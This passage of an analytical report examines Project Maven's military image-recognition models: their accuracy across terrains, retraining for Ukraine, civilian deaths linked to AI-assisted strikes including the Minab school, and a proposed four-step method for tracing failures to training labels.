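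None of these sources specifies whether accuracy means precision, recall or something else, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the fall from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines is too large to dismiss. The models and their training labels were the same, but the objects were different and the background changed from dusty ground to green jungle. Distribution shift is therefore the best explanation. Label errors are more likely to explain some of the mistakes in Afghanistan, where the terrain suited the models.

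In Ukraine the models also could not recognise objects in snow. The other sources describe desert as the terrain the models were best trained for, but Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that accuracy can drop below 30% in desert such as western Iraq, because the weather there can change the landscape abruptly.

If annotators are about as accurate as the analysts, who scored 84%, roughly 16% of their labels will be wrong or missing. The share may be lower, because an annotator can pause the video and zoom in. Manson told The Wire China that the project long struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for how well people did.

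There seem to be no newer public figures. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, said automated target recognition had "really earned its place", but Damchik did not say how often it was right.

### Retraining for Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was Maven's hardest test up to then. Its algorithms failed in snow and could not recognise Russian tanks. They also could not tell working tanks from those with their turrets blown off, so analysts couldn't use the algorithms to assess battle damage. The Americans collected satellite images of the tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms, whose scores then began to recover.

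Better labels may have been essential to this recovery. If Maven's class list had only "tank", annotators would have given working and burnt-out tanks the same label, and more images labeled that way would not have taught a model to tell them apart. But the old data probably contained few destroyed Russian tanks under any label. The retraining added new images and new labels together, so either or both could have caused the improvement.

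Manson does not say how long the retraining took, but Kraus writes that by May, after solving some early technical problems, the corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians. The first useful corrections therefore probably took less than three months. Although that is fast for a procurement programme, an army in the opening days of a war would need them sooner.

More than 1,500 algorithms competed for use in Ukraine in 2021 and 2022, and the project kept about two dozen, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Choosing so few from so many can make the winners look better than they are. Suppose 1,500 models all have a true accuracy of 60%, and each is tested on a separate set of 400 objects. By luck alone, the best two dozen will average about 66%. A second test on fresh images would show their true accuracy, but Manson's published interviews do not describe how the project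 chose the algorithms it kept.

Long after Maven reached Ukraine, it was still making ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. What that means for an analyst depends on how many real objects there are. If the software finds $d$ real objects per square kilometre, its precision is

$$\frac{d}{d+10}.$$

Precision is 83% over a tank column with 50 real detections per square kilometre, but 9% over farmland with one. The same model, trained on the same labels, can therefore look good or useless depending on how many targets are present. The low precision in Somalia may also be partly due to the small number of vehicles there.

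Ukraine now has its own store of labelled battlefield frames on the training platform that Livingstone described. There seems to be no public figure for how long it takes to correct those labels after a mistake is noticed at the front, or for how much each correction helps. Those two figures would be a better measure of the platform's value than its size.

### Images of Chinese ships

In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train algorithms to detect them. Some of the data was hard to get because the hard drives on P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft were wiped after each mission until the project overcame some resistance from the Navy. *Point, click, destroy* reports that hundreds of thousands of other inputs came from sources including port cameras, infrared systems, destroyers, buoys and dhows.

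The project has shown General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that an algorithm can recognise a Chinese destroyer. A demonstration like that shows what a model can do under favourable conditions. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be", despite the enormous amount of data.

Manson gives two reasons, neither of which originates in labeling. Some drone boats have only one camera, and a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt ship tracking. The team also had great trouble getting the algorithms to run on drones made by commercial companies, which had their own computer vision and saw no need for Maven's, although Manson understands that theirs drew on much less data.

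Spray is mainly a sensor problem, and adding a second lens would help more than adding a second annotator. But the labelling instructions could make it worse. If annotators skip every frame in which spray covers part of a ship, they will leave runs of missing boxes, the kind of gap that did lasting damage in Koksal and colleagues' drone tests. They could instead use the clear frames just before and after to locate the ship. Nobody seems to have published the instructions annotators follow or said who the annotators are.

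### Civilian deaths and correct detections

A detector can also be right about an object and still contribute to a disastrous decision. In October 2019, US special forces raided the Syrian compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts from Manson's book that Maven found a vehicle human observers had missed during the raid. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

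As far as anyone has reported, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was treating that vehicle as a threat, which is a separate judgement from labelling it a "car". (Lavender differs because its disputed label, "operative", was itself a judgement about a person.) The commander had little time and most of the surveillance was on the compound, so better vehicle labels would not have helped him identify who was in the vehicle.

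Shabibi also examined deaths in Somalia, using records kept by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Bot Mutiny reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017. In the two years after, it recorded 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths. Recorded deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52.

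This is evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer there, but only weak evidence that it made them more dangerous. Shortly before, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia, and officers lower in the chain of command could now approve them. The military also used private contractors more. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, the figures can't be used to separate the effect of the software from the effect of the rules. They also contain no information about labels.

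### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajaret Tayebe primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

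Press reports blame outdated intelligence. EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg investigation in which people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that military records still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility and that the Maven Smart System then included it among the recommended targets. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, adds that commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't linked to the main intelligence database.

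An outdated target record differs from a wrong training label because it describes only one place, and someone can correct it in a minute without retraining a model. Perfect labels on every image in Maven's training data would not have corrected the Minab record. With either kind of error, though, software can pass on an old human judgement to people who never see its date.

AI's role in the strike is also unclear. The recommendation could have come from a program that sorted existing records, without any image model analysing images of the school. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated information, according to 凤凰网. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. No public account shows that Maven had a model trained to recognise a school or to detect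 that a building's use had changed.

Hurried review is another possible cause. Bloomberg's sources said some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that work on target lists had shrunk from hours to minutes. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Manson, in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, cites an official who said AI had raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under 100 a day to 5,000. If a team of 20 had to vet 5,000 targets in a ten-hour day, each person would have less than two and a half minutes per target. A reviewer might notice a football pitch in that time, but would probably not search a second database.

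Official findings could settle some of this. The military opened an investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called on 13 July for the investigation's findings. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

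### How to trace a failure to labels

No one can attribute a death to faulty labels without first knowing whether a model was involved in the strike. In February 2024, US strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, had said that computer vision helped to identify targets for the strikes. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

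With better records, investigators could trace a failure in four steps:

1. They find the detection behind the decision, with its image, its score and the version of the model.
2. People who have not seen the original result relabel that image and others like it, using evidence from the ground where possible. This establishes whether the model was wrong. Google's engineers found vehicles that expert labellers had missed, so a disagreement with the labels is not enough.
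3. Investigators search the training data for similar objects and read their label histories, which record who labelled each one, when, under which instructions and whether a model proposed the answer. If there are almost no similar objects, distribution shift is the likely cause. If there are many and their labels are wrong, the labels become the main suspect.
4. Developers retrain the model on the same images with the same settings, changing only the labels. They repeat this several times, because results vary between training runs, and score each version on the relabelled failures and on other images it has never seen.

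If the failures disappear in the last step, the labels caused them. Retraining on new images as well would spoil the test, as the destroyed tanks in Ukraine show. Suppose developers train four versions of a model and measure how many destroyed tanks each one recognises as destroyed. These numbers are invented:

| Training images | Old labelling rules | Corrected labelling rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old images | 20% | 30% |
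| Old images plus new ones from Ukraine | 25% | 80% |

Correcting the labels adds only 10 points with the old images but 55 with the larger set. Adding images raises the score by 5 points under the old labeling rules and 50 under the corrected ones. Most of the improvement therefore requires both changes. A team that trained only the first and last versions would see a gain of 60 points but could not tell whether the new images or the new labels caused it. The test included 200 destroyed tanks, so chance could easily explain the 5-point difference but not the large ones.

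This experiment would be fairly cheap for NGA. Manson writes that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled training images. Relabelling them at the pace of Penquitt and colleagues' crowd workers would take 1,000 hours and cost about $100,000 at $100 an hour. The experiment would require that the old images and labels still exist in their original form, along with the instructions the annotators followed.
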